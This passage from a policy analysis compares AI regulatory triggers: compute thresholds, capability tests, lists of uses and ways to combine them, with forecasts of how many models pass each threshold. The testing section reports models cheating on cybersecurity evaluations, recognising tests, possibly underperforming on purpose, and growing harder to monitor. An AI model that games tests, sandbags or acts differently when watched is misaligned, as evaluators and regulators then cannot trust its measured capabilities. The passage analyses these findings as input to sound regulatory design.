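The rate ranged from a factor of 7 to 10 a year for game-based puzzles to a factor of 16 to 19 for mathematics. It slowed from a factor of 75 a year when a score was new to 4.7 two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive.

Other estimates differ a good deal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10 to 1,000 times a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5 times a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 on a second. The direction is clear, but a legislator should not write any of these numbers into a formula.

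Roodman and Bye measured the price of using models, not the compute needed to train them, so a 13-fold fall does not mean that a compute threshold should drop 13-fold every year. The effect on thresholds is indirect. If the trend continued, a run-time task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two, and a small firm with a modest model could afford reasoning that only large companies can pay for now.

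Capabilities also spread quickly to models that anyone can download. AISI found in 2026 that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a single consumer chip a year or less behind the frontier. So strict duties on the leading developers may give everyone else only a few months to prepare before a dangerous new capability reaches open models.

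### How many models pass the thresholds

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Kumar and Manning in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. These counts are approximate because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* points out, most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute.

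Kumar and Manning forecast the numbers in four steps:

1. They assumed that all computing used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of past growth in training compute (6.3 times a year) and another researcher's forecast (3.4 times), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
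3. They divided that share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023 about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
4. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

The table gives the median total number of models by the end of each year and the range that covers 90 percent of the runs.

| Training compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
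|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The EU could raise its threshold tenfold to limit the number of models it covers, but this would delay growth in that number by only about two years. The number of models forecast to be above 10^26 at the end of 2028 is slightly higher than the number forecast to be above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

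The forecasts deserve some caution. Kumar and Manning found that the real numbers for 2020 to 2023 fell inside their ranges, but they had also used those years to build the method. The year 2024 is a better check because they left it out when fitting the method. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 for that year and Epoch AI counted 24, although their forecast used the size of that year's largest model as an input. Their data also omit some less prominent models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low.

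These figures are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover. Some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and one company may release ten of them.

### Testing for capabilities

A test of what a model can do is more closely related to the harm than a count of operations, and it could cover the biology firm. But somebody has to decide to test the firm's model before anyone knows that it needs testing. A law could require every developer to test for every danger, but that would be absurd for the classifier company. If the law required tests only above a compute threshold, it would miss the biology firm again.

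Test results also depend on the method. Heim and Koessler note that slightly rewording a question can change a model's answers considerably, and that researchers use several competing benchmarks even for mathematics. Failing to find a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. AISI showed in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing a model can use during a test changes its measured capability, and even how fast the leading models seem to improve. A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed in a hundred. A legal capability threshold would therefore have to specify the computing budget as well as the task.

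Models also cheat on tests, as AISI found in all of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. A model that copies an answer instead of working it out can look more capable than it is, so careless testing might put a harmless model in the stricter tier.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. Some are weakening faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expected, according to their accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

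A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the possibility. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge model linked the model's awareness of a test to a substantive choice, but complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 hid a dangerous ability, though a model that recognises a test is better able to hide one.

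A law should therefore treat a demonstrated capability as a good reason to move a developer into a stricter tier, and a failed test as a much weaker reason to move one out. If a model designs a working cyberattack under proper supervision, it has the ability, whether or not it recognized that it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have deliberately underperformed, or the testers may have used too small a budget. This matters most in the EU, where a developer above the compute threshold can use benchmark results to argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

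### Lists, discretion and lobbying

The classifier company has none of these problems, because the EU's list explicitly includes what its product does. It can rely on that only while the list stays the same, and the Chinese model law would let a regulator change its list much more easily than the EU can. Faster updating generally gives officials more discretion, so a law that allows quick updates should at least require consultation, published reasons and time to comply.

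Each entry on a list names an industry, which can then lobby for its own removal. A compute threshold affects a few developers at once, so it is harder to add exemptions for one of them. Companies still lobby over thresholds, and opponents of SB 53 helped to raise its revenue threshold fivefold. That change is easy to see, but far fewer people will read the guideline in which South Korea's ministry narrowed "hiring" to "fully automated hiring".

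Under that wording, a company can also stay just outside the list. A "confirm" button would probably keep the classifier company out of the Korean tier, even if the recruiter spends only five seconds on each application. A developer just above a compute threshold can also get below it with a small change, but one far above it cannot. The laboratory would have to cut its training compute by two-thirds to get below 10^26 FLOP, and its model would probably be noticeably worse.

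A list could cover the biology firm better than a compute threshold does. The firm may not know what its model can do, but it knows that it is training a model to design proteins. An entry for "AI intended to design biological sequences" would be clear, though it would also cover hundreds of harmless university projects.

### Combining triggers

Heim and Koessler would follow the compute filter with capability tests to determine which safeguards each model needs. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

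A hypothetical example shows the appeal of filtering models by compute before testing them. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, five of them dangerous. A test identifies 90 percent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Now suppose a compute filter leaves only 50 models to test, including four of the dangerous ones.

| | Test every model | Test only models above the filter |
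|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,000 | 50 |
| Dangerous models found, on average | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged | About 50 | About 2 |

The filter avoids 950 tests and nearly all the false alarms, but misses about one more dangerous model. That tradeoff is good if the missed model could only write spam, but terrible if it could help start a pandemic. No later stage can correct the mistake, because nobody examines a model the filter has removed.

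A law's coverage depends as much on how it joins its triggers as on which ones it uses. South Korea and California join their tests with "and", so adding a test can only shrink the tier. The Commission's power to designate smaller models works like an "or" and can only enlarge the EU's tier. Joining triggers with "or" is safer where one missed model could do great harm, but it gives officials more discretion and more work.

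The workload is a serious objection to the two-stage design. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028, the 40 safety staff that the EU's AI Office had before August 2026 would each be responsible for about four models, even if nobody designated any smaller ones.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models manageable. Hooker suggests setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, and basing it on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Kumar and Manning consider covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest existing one, which would bring in a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. If the regulator set the threshold every three months, developers would still know it before training.

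But a moving threshold, like the EU's moving capability standard, can exempt a model that is as dangerous as ever. Suppose the largest model so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25 and the laboratory well above it. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. The laboratory could then train another model the same size as its last one and fall outside the tier, even though neither its model nor the world's defences had changed.

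Covering all three developers would take at least three triggers joined by "or": compute for the laboratory, a list of uses for the classifier company and a separate rule for biological models. The EU already has the first two. The third could start with registration and one test for dangerous biological capabilities, with heavier duties only if the test found any. Even that might be hard on the biology firm, because an outside evaluation could easily cost more than the $139,000 the firm spent on computing. If governments want such firms tested, they should probably run the tests themselves or help pay for them.
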